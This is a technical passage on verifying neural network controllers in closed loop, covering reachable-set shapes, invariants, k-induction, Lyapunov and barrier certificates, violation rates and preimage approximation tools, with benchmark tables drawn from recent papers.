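A verifier can enclose a real network's output between two lines, even though the network is not exactly linear. Suppose it finds that u always lies within 0.05 of −0.5x. The next state is then within 0.05 of 0.5x, so a range of width w becomes one of width 0.5w + 0.1. Starting from 1, the widths are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, approaching 0.2. The approximation adds error at every step, but the controller's corrections keep it from building up.

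With several state variables, boxes cause a further loss of precision called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

The CLIPPER tool from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) can reduce both losses by treating several time steps as a single long computation. Its default mode puts a new box around the states after every step, which is fast but discards how the variables depend on each other and on earlier states. Its slower mode bounds a later state directly in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. If the result is still inconclusive, CLIPPER splits the problem by cutting the starting set, the set of states at an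 intermediate step, or both. In a test on two systems with 96 pieces each, allowing intermediate cuts made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting set.

### Choosing a shape for the sets

The shape of the computed sets determines which relations between variables survive from one step to the next.

| Shape | What it preserves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The range of each variable | Loses all relations between variables |
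| Zonotope | Linear relations, including rotations | Cannot follow a curved set |
| Polynomial zonotope | Curved relations | The description grows quickly and needs trimming |
| Taylor model | The state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an error interval | Can lose accuracy on wide sets |
| Template polyhedron | Limits in directions the user chooses | Depends on a good choice of directions |
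| Hybrid zonotope | Exact sets for ReLU networks, through variables that are either −1 or 1 | The number of combinations can grow exponentially |

A *polynomial zonotope* extends an ordinary zonotope by allowing powers and products of the noise terms. For example, x = α and y = α², with α between −1 and 1, describe a piece of a parabola exactly, while an ordinary zonotope would have to cover the area around it. Adding and multiplying such expressions gives another polynomial zonotope, so a plant with polynomial equations needs no approximation at this step. Functions such as tanh must be approximated, so a tool replaces each one with a polynomial plus a guaranteed error bound.

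Most tools approximate the function with a Taylor polynomial, which matches its value and derivatives at the centre of the input range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that Taylor polynomials fail on wide ranges. Beyond a certain distance from the centre, adding more terms makes the approximation worse. That distance depends on where the function becomes infinite in the complex plane, and for a sigmoid that switches between two control modes, it shrinks as the switch becomes sharper. A Chebyshev polynomial spreads the error over the whole input range and has no such limit. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range of values, while a degree-10 Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times wider.

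The advantage is far smaller in closed loop. Xie and Alanwar measured the widest starting set for which each method could complete its analysis. With polynomials of degree 4, the Chebyshev version handled sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide on a pendulum and two oscillators. The ratio reached 1.67 on TORA, a standard problem in which a rotating weight stabilises a cart. On the starting sets published for four benchmark controllers, the two versions proved the same properties and their sets agreed to eight digits. Both versions put a new box around the set at each step, which limits them more than the choice of polynomial does. Xie and Alanwar also report that Chebyshev's lead shrank after they gave the Taylor version better error bounds. Chebyshev polynomials are worth trying for a controller with sharp switching and a wide starting set, but splitting that set in two may work just as well.

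### What the 2026 tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying dynamical systems, has a category for plants with neural network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on twelve of its problems. They report that CLIPPER solves ten, but in four of those the property is false, so "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed the sets. The table omits those four and lists the other eight problems, with times in seconds and a dash where a tool failed or did not support the problem.

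| System | State variables | Steps | Time covered | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 s | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 20 s | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 50 | 10 s | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 s | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 6 s | 865 | 265 | – | – |
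| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 6 s | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 s | – | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 5 s | – | – | – | – |

Counting only proofs, CLIPPER solved six problems and CORA solved five. CORA was faster on the three problems in which a vehicle turns, probably because its zonotopes can rotate and CLIPPER's boxes cannot. None of the six tools proved the quadrotor or docking problems. The quadrotor has twelve state variables. Docking has only four and a linear plant, but its starting set is large, with each position coordinate ranging from 70 to 106, and its network has 512 tanh neurons.

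Closed-loop proofs still cover short runs and small problems compared with what verifiers can do for a single decision. The longest run in the table covers 40 seconds, and no tool could prove it. The main obstacle for these controllers seems to be the plant rather than the network. CLIPPER can split on neurons as well as on states, but it never split on a neuron in any of the twelve problems. On the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from approximating the car's motion. Training still matters. Navigation 1 and 2 differ only in the controller, and CORA took 265 seconds on the first but 7 on the second, whose controller was trained to resist disturbed inputs.

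Working from both ends also shortens the chain of approximations. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes sets forwards from the start for most of the run and backwards from the target for the last few steps. Disturbances can send one state to several successors, so the backward set depends on what is being proved. For safety, FABRIC must overestimate the set of states that could reach the unsafe set, and the proof is complete if the last forward set avoids this overestimate. For a goal, it must underestimate the set of states that will reach the goal whatever the disturbance, and the last forward set must lie entirely inside this underestimate.

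FABRIC runs separate proofs for safety and for reaching the goal, whereas one forward analysis covers both. On the largest unicycle controller, FABRIC's two proofs took 793 seconds in total, compared with 2,928 seconds for the forward analysis. But FABRIC took about twice as long as the forward analysis on attitude control, and 17 to 26 seconds on TORA, where the forward analysis took 2 to 3. FABRIC is therefore most useful when a long forward analysis has become slow. The controllers in these tests were trained to imitate a conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning, but the method works the same way for both.

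### Invariants

A proof that covers 50 steps does not show that step 51 is safe. To cover a run of any length, the verifier needs an *invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is always safe.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, find invariants by reachability analysis. They compute X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, and stop when a new set Xₖ lies inside the union of the earlier ones, because no later step can leave that union. If the union also contains no state in B, the proof is complete.

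A looser set can sometimes complete a proof that the exact sets cannot. With x′ = 0.5x and a start in [1, 2], the exact sets are [0.5, 1], then [0.25, 0.5], and so on. Each contains new values closer to zero, so the procedure never stops. The looser set [0, 2] is an invariant, because halving any number in it gives another number in it. However, bounding x and u separately on [0, 2] would give [−1, 2], and the proof would fail because that range extends below zero. A looser set therefore helps only if the computed next set stays inside it.

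Bacci and colleagues enclose the reachable states in template polyhedra. The user picks a list of directions d, and for each one the tool computes the largest value of d·x over the reachable states. In their cruise control task, a car follows another driving at a constant 28 metres per second. Boxes don't preserve the relation between the two cars' positions, so the analysis wrongly reports a possible crash. Octagons also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, which preserves the gap between the cars. However, they still bound each car's position, which grows forever, so the analysis finds no invariant. It finds one with a template that bounds the gap and the relative speed but not the cars' positions.

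For each action, the tool uses mixed-integer programming to find the extreme next states possible when the network scores that action highest. Bacci and colleagues applied the method to controllers trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each, and each proof had a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Task | Sensor noise | Time step | Proved safe for ever | Average time |
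|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | None | 0.1 s | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | None | 0.1 s | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control | ±0.05 | 0.1 s | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole | None | 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole | None | 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The drop from 20 to 5 came from an error of at most 5 centimetres in the measured gap and 0.05 metres per second in the measured speed. Bacci and colleagues take this as a sign that few controllers stay safe under noise. The method cannot prove a controller unsafe, though, so some of the other 17 may be safe but too hard to verify in 300 seconds.

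The cart-pole proofs cover only the pole. The template leaves out the cart's position, and the track has no ends, so a controller that keeps the pole up while driving away indefinitely would pass. Gymnasium's version would end that run once the cart was 2.4 units from the centre.

Bacci and colleagues also tried analysing the network separately from the plant. They found the range of sensor readings for which the network could choose each action, then used those ranges as rules for the plant. This failed for every controller, which supports analysing the network and plant together.

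### Induction over several steps

Invariants can also come from induction. The simplest version proves that the starting states are good and that every good state leads to another good state. This often fails because "good" includes states that the system never reaches. *k-induction* makes the second condition easier to satisfy:

- No run leaves the good states within its first k states.
- Whenever k states in a row are good, the next one is good too.

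For example, a plant might have two state variables that update as x′ = y and y′ = −0.5x, where a state is good if |x| ≤ 1. Ordinary induction fails because the state x = 0, y = 5 is good but its successor has x = 5. The proof succeeds with k = 2 because the value of x two steps later is always −0.5 times its present value, so if |x| ≤ 1 now, |x| ≤ 0.5 two steps from now. The first condition holds if the run starts with both |x| and |y| at most 1.

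*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) combines k-induction with a search for violations of up to k steps. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, starts at k = 1, searches for a violation and attempts to prove the property by induction, then increases k if neither succeeds. The original whiRL could only search for violations, which left two of Aurora's four properties open. The new results list k = 1 or k = 2 for all four, so induction appears to have settled the two open properties by k = 2.

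When a property fails, Amir and colleagues search for the nearest version that holds. For example, the Aurora controller does not always lower its sending rate at once under heavy packet loss, which they define as a ratio of data sent to data received of at least 2. They therefore search for a higher threshold above which Aurora always does so, repeatedly halving the interval between 2 and some maximum M and verifying the property from the midpoint up to M. An engineer can compare the verified range with the conditions on a real network.

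### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Another approach is to describe the invariant by a function and check a condition on a single step. This avoids propagating sets of states through time, so errors cannot accumulate over a long run. The difficult part is finding a suitable function.

A *barrier function* h is at least zero on a chosen set C of safe states and negative outside it. In continuous time, let f(x, π(x)) be the rate at which the state changes under the controller π. The condition is

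∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) for every x in C,

for some α > 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. Well inside C, h may fall, but as the state approaches the edge h tends to zero, and so does the permitted rate of fall. No run can therefore cross the edge. The user still has to check that C contains every starting state and no unsafe one.

A *Lyapunov function* V proves stability. It is zero at the equilibrium x* and positive everywhere else, like an energy. If g(x) is the next state in discrete time, the condition is

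V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1, so V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step and the state converges to x*. For the two controllers at the start of this section, V(x) = x² is a natural choice. With u = −0.5x, the next value of V is 0.25x², so the condition holds with κ = 0.75. With u = −2.5x it is 2.25x², and the condition fails.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check such conditions with α,β-CROWN. The method combines the controller, the plant model and V into one large function, which the tool bounds and splits like any other network. For continuous time, the function also includes the calculation of the gradient ∇V.

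The tool accepts only boxes as input regions, but the condition usually holds only on a *sublevel set*, the states where V(x) is below some limit ρ. Requiring it on a whole box D would reject many good controllers, because it may fail in the corners. Li and colleagues therefore check that every x in D satisfies

(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in D) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

States with V(x) ≥ ρ satisfy the condition automatically. At all other states, V decreases and the next state stays in the box, so the run remains in the sublevel set and converges. Similarly, the barrier condition becomes "the inequality holds or h(x) < 0".

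In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the equilibrium, where V is too close to zero for the bounds to be conclusive. The verifier then has two conditions to check over the box:

- ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x), or V(x) < c₁, or V(x) > c₂.
- f(x, π(x)) does not point out of the box, or x is not on the edge of the box, or V(x) > c₂.

Together these prove that every run starting with V(x) ≤ c₂ enters the small region V(x) ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The proof does not show that the state reaches the exact equilibrium.

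The same approach can cover disturbances. Suppose a disturbance w can raise V by at most ν in one step, so that V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a state that starts in the set V(x) ≤ ρ stays in it. In the example with x′ = 0.5x + w and |w| ≤ 0.05, choosing V(x) = |x| gives κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.05, so any ρ of at least 0.1 works.

Two details in the tutorial could mislead someone who copies its examples. One code example accepts V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 0.000001 instead of requiring the left-hand side to be at most zero. With this tolerance, V need not shrink below about 0.00001, so the check proves convergence to a small region, not to a point. The final barrier condition takes the maximum over all available actions, which shows that a safe action exists in every state, but not that the network chooses it. Verifying a trained controller requires the version of the condition that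 uses the network's own action, π(x).

Finding V or h is often harder than checking it. Developers commonly train V as a second network with the controller, using counterexamples from failed checks as new training data. Li and colleagues also describe training directly on the verifier's bounds, and report that a quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify. The LSNC-ReLU problems in the network verification competition are checks of this kind. A successful proof may cover only a small sublevel set, so the engineer should compare that set with the states in which the machine will operate.

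### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps hidden values from one step to the next, which helps when a single sensor reading does not reveal the full state. The same reading can then lead to different actions, so the verifier has to include the hidden values in the state. It can unroll the network into an ordinary network that grows with every step, or over-approximate it with a simpler network, which may leave the result undecided.

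*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for recurrent ReLU networks without unrolling them. Each unstable neuron adds a variable that must be −1 or 1. To keep the sets manageable, the user can cap the number of these variables, and the method then replaces the neurons that matter least with linear bounds. The plant is a recurrent network trained to imitate the real system, so an exact set for this network can miss states that the real plant reaches. Zhang and Xu also assume that all hidden values start at zero, although the method can start from other values. An engineer has to check the hidden values if the controller takes over mid-run.

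### What every closed-loop proof assumes

A closed-loop proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant. If the real plant can do something that the model excludes, the proof no longer guarantees anything, even if the difference looks small. In the example with u = −0.5x, the state never drops below zero. Suppose the sensor reading arrives one step late, so that x′ equals x minus half the previous x. If the current and previous states are both 1, the next three states are 0.5, 0 and −0.25. If negative values mean a collision, the delay makes the controller unsafe despite the proof.

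The model also includes assumptions about other people and machines. In the cruise control task of Bacci and colleagues, the car in front never changes speed, so the proof that their controllers are safe "for unbounded time" does not cover what happens when that car brakes. The cruise control problem in ARCH-COMP does include a braking car, but only for one braking manoeuvre and five seconds.

**Disturbances.** An engineer can cover modelling errors by adding a disturbance to each step. If tests and physical arguments show that the real next state always lies within some distance of the predicted one, a proof that allows disturbances of that size also applies to the real plant. Adding disturbances makes the sets of possible states larger and the proof harder. Most published benchmarks avoid this difficulty. Of the systems in CLIPPER's tests, only the unicycle model of a car has a stated nonzero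 disturbance, which changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. If the disturbances or the controller's choices are random, these methods cover every possible outcome, however unlikely, without estimating its probability.

**Sampling time.** Most of these tools model the plant in discrete steps, but a real machine moves continuously, so their proofs do not cover the time between steps. A robot travelling at 10 metres per second moves two metres in a 0.2-second step, so it could pass through a one-metre obstacle without any computed set touching it. The discrete model may also be inaccurate at the steps. CLIPPER's tests use Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. Xie and Alanwar use a more accurate method, but they note that covering the continuous system would still require a bound on the remaining error and another on the motion within each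 step. Continuous-time tools such as CORA can include both bounds.

A proof also needs a correct description of its model, and two of the papers above give settings that make their results impossible. For TORA 1, Akinwande and colleagues state an Euler step of one second and a permitted range of −2 to 2 for the cart's position. With that step, every run puts the cart below −2.1 after three steps, whatever the controller does. Yet their table shows five tools proving that the cart stays in range for 20 steps. The tests probably used a smaller step, since five tools are unlikely to share the same error. For cruise control, Bacci and colleagues give starting gaps of 30 to 50 metres, speeds of 36 and 28 metres per second, and braking of 1 metre per second squared. The gap shrinks by 32 metres before the rear car slows to the speed of the car in front, so a car that starts 30 metres behind must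 crash. These mistakes may be only in the text, but a reader cannot tell which starting states or time step the proofs cover. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore obtain the files that the verifier used.

**Perception.** Nearly all the proofs above assume that the controller receives the true state, or a value close to it. A controller that uses a camera receives an image instead, and no equation gives the exact image for each state. Researchers can replace the camera with a *generative network*, which produces an image from the state and a few random numbers. The proof then covers only the images this network can produce, which may not include glare, dirt on the lens or an unfamiliar vehicle.

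Even with this simplification, the problem is difficult. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system with only two state variables, the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. Earlier work had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. The team proved 1,116 of these safe, but 1,105 needed no analysis of the network because drag alone would stop the car in time. Only the other 11 were proved safe by analyzing the camera and controller, and 2,752 cells remained undecided.

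## Measuring how often or how widely a property fails

A single counterexample is enough for a verdict of "violated", so a network that fails on a tiny part of the input region gets the same verdict as one that fails on half of it. This matters most for broad rules of behaviour, which almost every trained network breaks somewhere. To compare two such networks, an engineer needs to know how much of the region each one fails on, where those failures are, and how likely the machine is to encounter those inputs.

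### The violation rate

The *violation rate* is the share of a property's input region, by volume, on which the property fails. If f is the controller's function, X the region and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the violation rate is the volume of {x in X : f(x) is not in Y} divided by the volume of X. Corsi and colleagues introduced it in 2021 along with ProVe, their box-splitting tool. Boxes on which the property fails throughout count towards the violation rate, and boxes on which it holds throughout count towards the *safe rate*.

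Boxes that straddle the border between passing and failing inputs stay undecided. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property fails wherever x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which is 12.5% of the square. Even if the bounds on every box are exact, halving both inputs in each round gives only a range. (Boxes that touch the border at a single corner count as decided here, since a corner has no volume.)

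| Rounds | Fails throughout | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 0% and 25% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% and 18.75% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 6.25% | 9.4% and 15.6% |

The undecided share halves with each round, and this remains roughly true with more inputs if the border is smooth. But the number of undecided boxes, and with it the work, doubles each round with two inputs and grows sixteenfold with five. Loose bounds on the network leave more boxes undecided.

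A published violation rate may be the lower or upper end of the range. Corsi and colleagues define the rate by counting only boxes that fail throughout, which gives the lower end. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which is true only if undecided boxes count as failures. After three rounds, one engineer could therefore report 9.4% and another 15.6% for the same network. Reporting both ends is better.

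### Violation rates and collisions

Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violation rate is related to accidents. They trained collision avoidance networks with Rainbow, a variant of Q-learning, and picked six that reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. The rates measure how often a network breaks either of two rules, which forbid turning left if an intruder is close on the left and turning right if one is close on the right. They also included a network that satisfies all 15 standard ACAS Xu properties for comparison.

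| Network | Violation rate on the two rules | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| acas_50 | about 50% | 14.21% |
| acas_40 | about 40% | 9.34% |
| acas_30 | about 30% | 8.22% |
| acas_20 | about 20% | 5.04% |
| acas_10 | about 10% | 3.71% |
| acas_05 | about 5% | 0.72% |
| Satisfies all 15 standard properties | Not given | 0.56% |

Both measures rank the six networks in the same order, although the networks earn similar rewards. Two simple rules, written without expert knowledge of collision avoidance, were enough to find a network that did almost as well as the one that satisfies all 15 properties.

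The collision figures need caution. Corsi and colleagues got them by comparing the networks' choices with the correct advisories in a published data set of dangerous situations, without flying the encounters, even in simulation. Both columns therefore measure wrong single decisions, so some agreement between them is to be expected. The table also covers only six networks, which the team chose to span the range, and gives no error margins.

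The table also doesn't provide a way to convert a violation rate into a collision rate. Halving the violation rate from 40% to 20% cut the estimated collision rate by less than half, but halving it from 10% to 5% cut the estimated collision rate to a fifth.

The violation rate also helps developers choose when to stop training. In their navigation and robot arm tasks, Corsi and colleagues found that the safe rate was high at first, probably because an untrained robot hardly goes anywhere. It later rose and fell with little relation to the success rate, then dropped towards the end as the robots learned shorter, riskier paths. A developer who saves several versions of a network during training can pick the one with the lowest violation rate among those that perform well.

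### Volume is not probability

Corsi and colleagues also call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. They support this with two plots for cart-pole. One shows the states visited in 10,000 episodes, and the other shows the states that violate a property. The controller rarely visited the violating states, so in this case it has a small probability of meeting them.

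A controller with a low violation rate can still make wrong decisions often. Suppose a property covers every lean of a pole from −12 to 12 degrees, and the network chooses the wrong push only when the pole is within 0.12 degrees of upright. That band is 1% of the range, so the violation rate is 1%. But a controller that keeps the pole nearly upright might spend 20% of its time in the band, which would make one decision in five wrong.

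A valid upper bound on the probability of a wrong decision is M times the violation rate, where M is a number such that the controller visits no part of the region more than M times as often as uniform sampling would. In the example, M is at least 20. Corsi and colleagues in effect assume that M is 1, which requires the controller to visit all parts of the region equally often.

Failures can also accumulate over a run. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a run of 500 decisions would have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one wrong decision. But many wrong decisions do no harm because the controller corrects them at the next step. The probability that a run fails can therefore be far above or far below the violation rate.

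The main argument for using volume is that it needs no assumption about which states the controller will meet. How often each state occurs depends on the policy, the users and the weather, and changes whenever one of them does. In the cart-pole plots, for example, ordinary testing would almost never reach the violating states, but a gust of wind or a faulty sensor might take the controller there. The violation rate gives these states the same weight as any others.

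However, a violation rate measured by volume depends on the chosen region and the scale of the inputs. Suppose a network fails whenever an intruder is between 1 and 100 feet away, and the region covers distances from 1 to 10,000 feet. The violation rate is 1% if the input is the distance, but 50% if the input is its logarithm. An engineer can also lower the rate without changing the network by adding safe states to the region. Violation rates are therefore comparable only between networks tested on the same region and the same scale. If the engineer has recorded states from simulation or operation, it is also useful to count how many of them fall inside the failing boxes.

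### Why exact counting is hard

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to compute the violation rate exactly. The method uses a complete verifier to check whether any input in a box of inputs fails and whether any passes. If all fail or all pass, the box is finished. If some fail and some pass, the method splits the box and repeats the checks on each part. On a grid of inputs with two decimal places, the paper's example network fails at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

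The method quickly becomes impractical. It took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

Marzari and colleagues also prove that counting violating inputs is *#P-complete*. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, when a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. The proof reuses the earlier translation of a 3-SAT puzzle into a network, in which each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violating inputs would therefore also count the puzzle's solutions. The argument assumes that inputs lie on a finite grid, such as the numbers that a computer can represent. Counting solutions can be harder than deciding whether one exists. For some simpler puzzles, computers can find one solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast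 way to count them all.

Even a guaranteed approximation to within a fixed factor is hard, because it would show whether the count is zero. But estimating the rate to within a fraction of a percentage point is easy if you run the network on random inputs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) did this with a million samples for one ACAS Xu network on property 2, and found in 0.6 seconds that 0.75% of the inputs fail. The sampling error is about 0.02 percentage points at 99% confidence.

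This simple method does much better than CountingProVe, the approximation from Marzari and colleagues' counting paper. CountingProVe samples violating inputs, cuts the region at their median and keeps one half at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count up to the whole region and reduces it slightly. Each run overestimates the true rate with a probability of at most 98.6%, so the chance that all 350 runs overestimate it is below 1%, and the lowest result is a lower bound with 99% confidence. Running the same procedure on the passing inputs gives an upper bound. For the same ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took 246 minutes and placed the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%.

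An engineer who needs only the violation rate should therefore sample. But sampling cannot prove that the rate is exactly zero, and it does not show which regions fail.

### Mapping the failing region

The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to them. The preimage of the unacceptable outputs is the failing region, and that of the acceptable outputs is the safe region. Three recent methods approximate preimages.

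*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear bounds that verifiers compute to find regions of the input space where a property certainly fails. Take the neuron h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) from earlier, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the property fails when h > 0.25. The lower line is h ≥ α(x₁ − x₂), so the property certainly fails wherever α(x₁ − x₂) > 0.25. This region covers 12.5% of the square when α = 0.5, 28.1% (the whole failing region) when α = 1, and nothing when α = 0. PREMAP adjusts α to make the proved region as large as possible, whereas an ordinary verifier adjusts it to tighten the worst-case bound.

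The upper line gives an over-approximation in the same way. Here h ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, so the property can fail only where x₁ − x₂ > −0.5, which is 87.5% of the square. PREMAP then splits on inputs or neurons to narrow the gap between the two regions. On a parking task where the network had only 20 hidden neurons, PREMAP took about one second to cover 95.7% of the region for one parking space, while an exact method took 52 minutes.

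PREMAP can also prove requirements such as "at least 90% of the region passes" by finding a region of that size that is proved safe. The regions are sound, but Zhang and colleagues estimate their volumes by random sampling, so a strict proof of the 90% requires computing the volumes exactly.

**ε-ProVe**, from Marzari and colleagues' paper on enumerating safe regions, splits the input region into boxes as ProVe does, but tests each box with 3,500 random samples instead of computing bounds. If all the samples pass, the box counts as safe. A 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks justifies this. If more than 0.5% of a box fails, the probability that all 3,500 samples pass is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, this gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every accepted box is safe.

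ε-ProVe leaves out boxes that are still undecided at its precision limit, so it underestimates the safe region. For the ACAS Xu network above, it found 97.47% of the inputs to be safe, compared with 99.25% by plain sampling. Marzari and colleagues describe this as a difference of 1.81%. But an engineer who treats everything outside the safe boxes as failing would get a violation rate of 2.53%, more than three times the sampled value.

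The guaranteed coverage also falls quickly as the number of inputs, d, grows. If the safe region consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest box that the tool considers, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it. With k = 10, the guarantee is 64% for two inputs and 33% for five. It is less than 1% for a robot with 22 inputs, although ε-ProVe found nearly all of the safe region when tested on such a robot.

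*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents **RF-ProVe**, which aims to produce fewer and larger boxes. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees to predict which inputs belong to the preimage. Each branch of a tree ends in a box. RF-ProVe takes the boxes in which every sample belongs to the preimage, tests them with new samples, and discards a box if any new sample does not belong. On the lunar lander task, this second test reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong from 3.5% to 0.3%.

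The stated confidence of 99.9% seems to apply to each box separately. The paper's formula gives 1,378 samples per box, and the reported total of under 1.5 million samples for 1,024 boxes matches this. With many boxes, the chance that at least one exceeds the error limit is larger. Correcting for this takes only about 2.5 times as many samples, since about 3,450 per box would give 99.9% confidence for 32,000 boxes together. RF-ProVe also skips the second test for boxes that already contain enough of the original samples, which weakens the guarantee because it chose those boxes for having no bad samples.

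The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the methods using results from the RF-ProVe paper. In the table, coverage is the share of the preimage that a method found, and error is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the preimage. The last column, from the RF-ProVe paper, gives the number of pieces. VCAS is a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. In Dubins rejoin, an aircraft returns to its place beside another.

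| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s | 131 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s | 15 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s | 122 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s | 15 |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s | 66 |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s | 72 |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s | 22 |
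| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s | 97 |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s | 440 |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s | 42 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s | 1,002 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s | 4,929 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s | 136 |

The approximate methods stopped once they reached a target of 75% for cart-pole and lunar lander and 90% for the other two tasks. Some of them missed the target, but only on Dubins rejoin. ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on cart-pole and lunar lander, so RF-ProVe's main advantage is that it returns far fewer boxes, which makes its output easier for people to inspect.

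The coverage in these experiments is of the region where a network prefers one particular action. The survey calls this region the "unsafe preimage", but that action may well be the right one. The figures therefore compare the methods' speed fairly but don't measure how unsafe these controllers are.

Incomplete coverage is a serious limitation if the boxes are meant to warn of danger, because 75% coverage of a failing region leaves a quarter of the dangerous inputs outside every box. It is safer to map the region where the property holds and treat everything else as suspect. Every input in the mapped region then satisfies the property if PREMAP is used, though a small share may not if the region is mapped with the sampling methods.

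### Bounding the probability that a run fails

Violation rates and preimages describe single decisions. Bounding the probability that a whole run fails also requires a model of the plant and of anything random in the system. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), the randomness came from machine faults. The controller in the experiments always chose the same action in the same state, but the machine carried out that action twice with probability 0.2.

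The tool MOSAIC groups the states into boxes and splits each box until the controller takes the same action everywhere in it. This produces a Markov decision process with finitely many states, from which a standard program can compute upper bounds on the probability of failure. MOSAIC took about 50 minutes to analyze seven steps of a pendulum task and about 30 minutes for seven steps of cart-pole.

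A policy that draws its actions at random is harder to analyse, because the action probabilities vary from state to state. Within a group of states, the verifier can only say that the probability of braking lies, for example, between 0.8 and 0.9. Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore use an *interval Markov decision process*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. They build and solve it in five steps:

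1. Group the starting states into *abstract states*. Each is a polyhedron, such as all states with a gap of 5 to 6 metres and a closing speed of 0 to 1 metre per second.
2. Bound the probability of each action in the abstract state. Mixed-integer programming finds the highest and lowest score of each action, and softmax turns these into probabilities.
3. If the range for any action is wider than a threshold φ, split the abstract state and bound the pieces separately.
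4. Use the plant model to find an abstract state that contains every possible result of each action. Repeat from step 2 until the process covers k time steps.
5. Compute the highest probability of reaching a failure within k steps, assuming the worst piece of each abstract state and the worst probabilities within each range. This step is called *probabilistic model checking*.

The real system is one of the cases that the last step covers, so its probability of failure from any starting state cannot be higher than the result.

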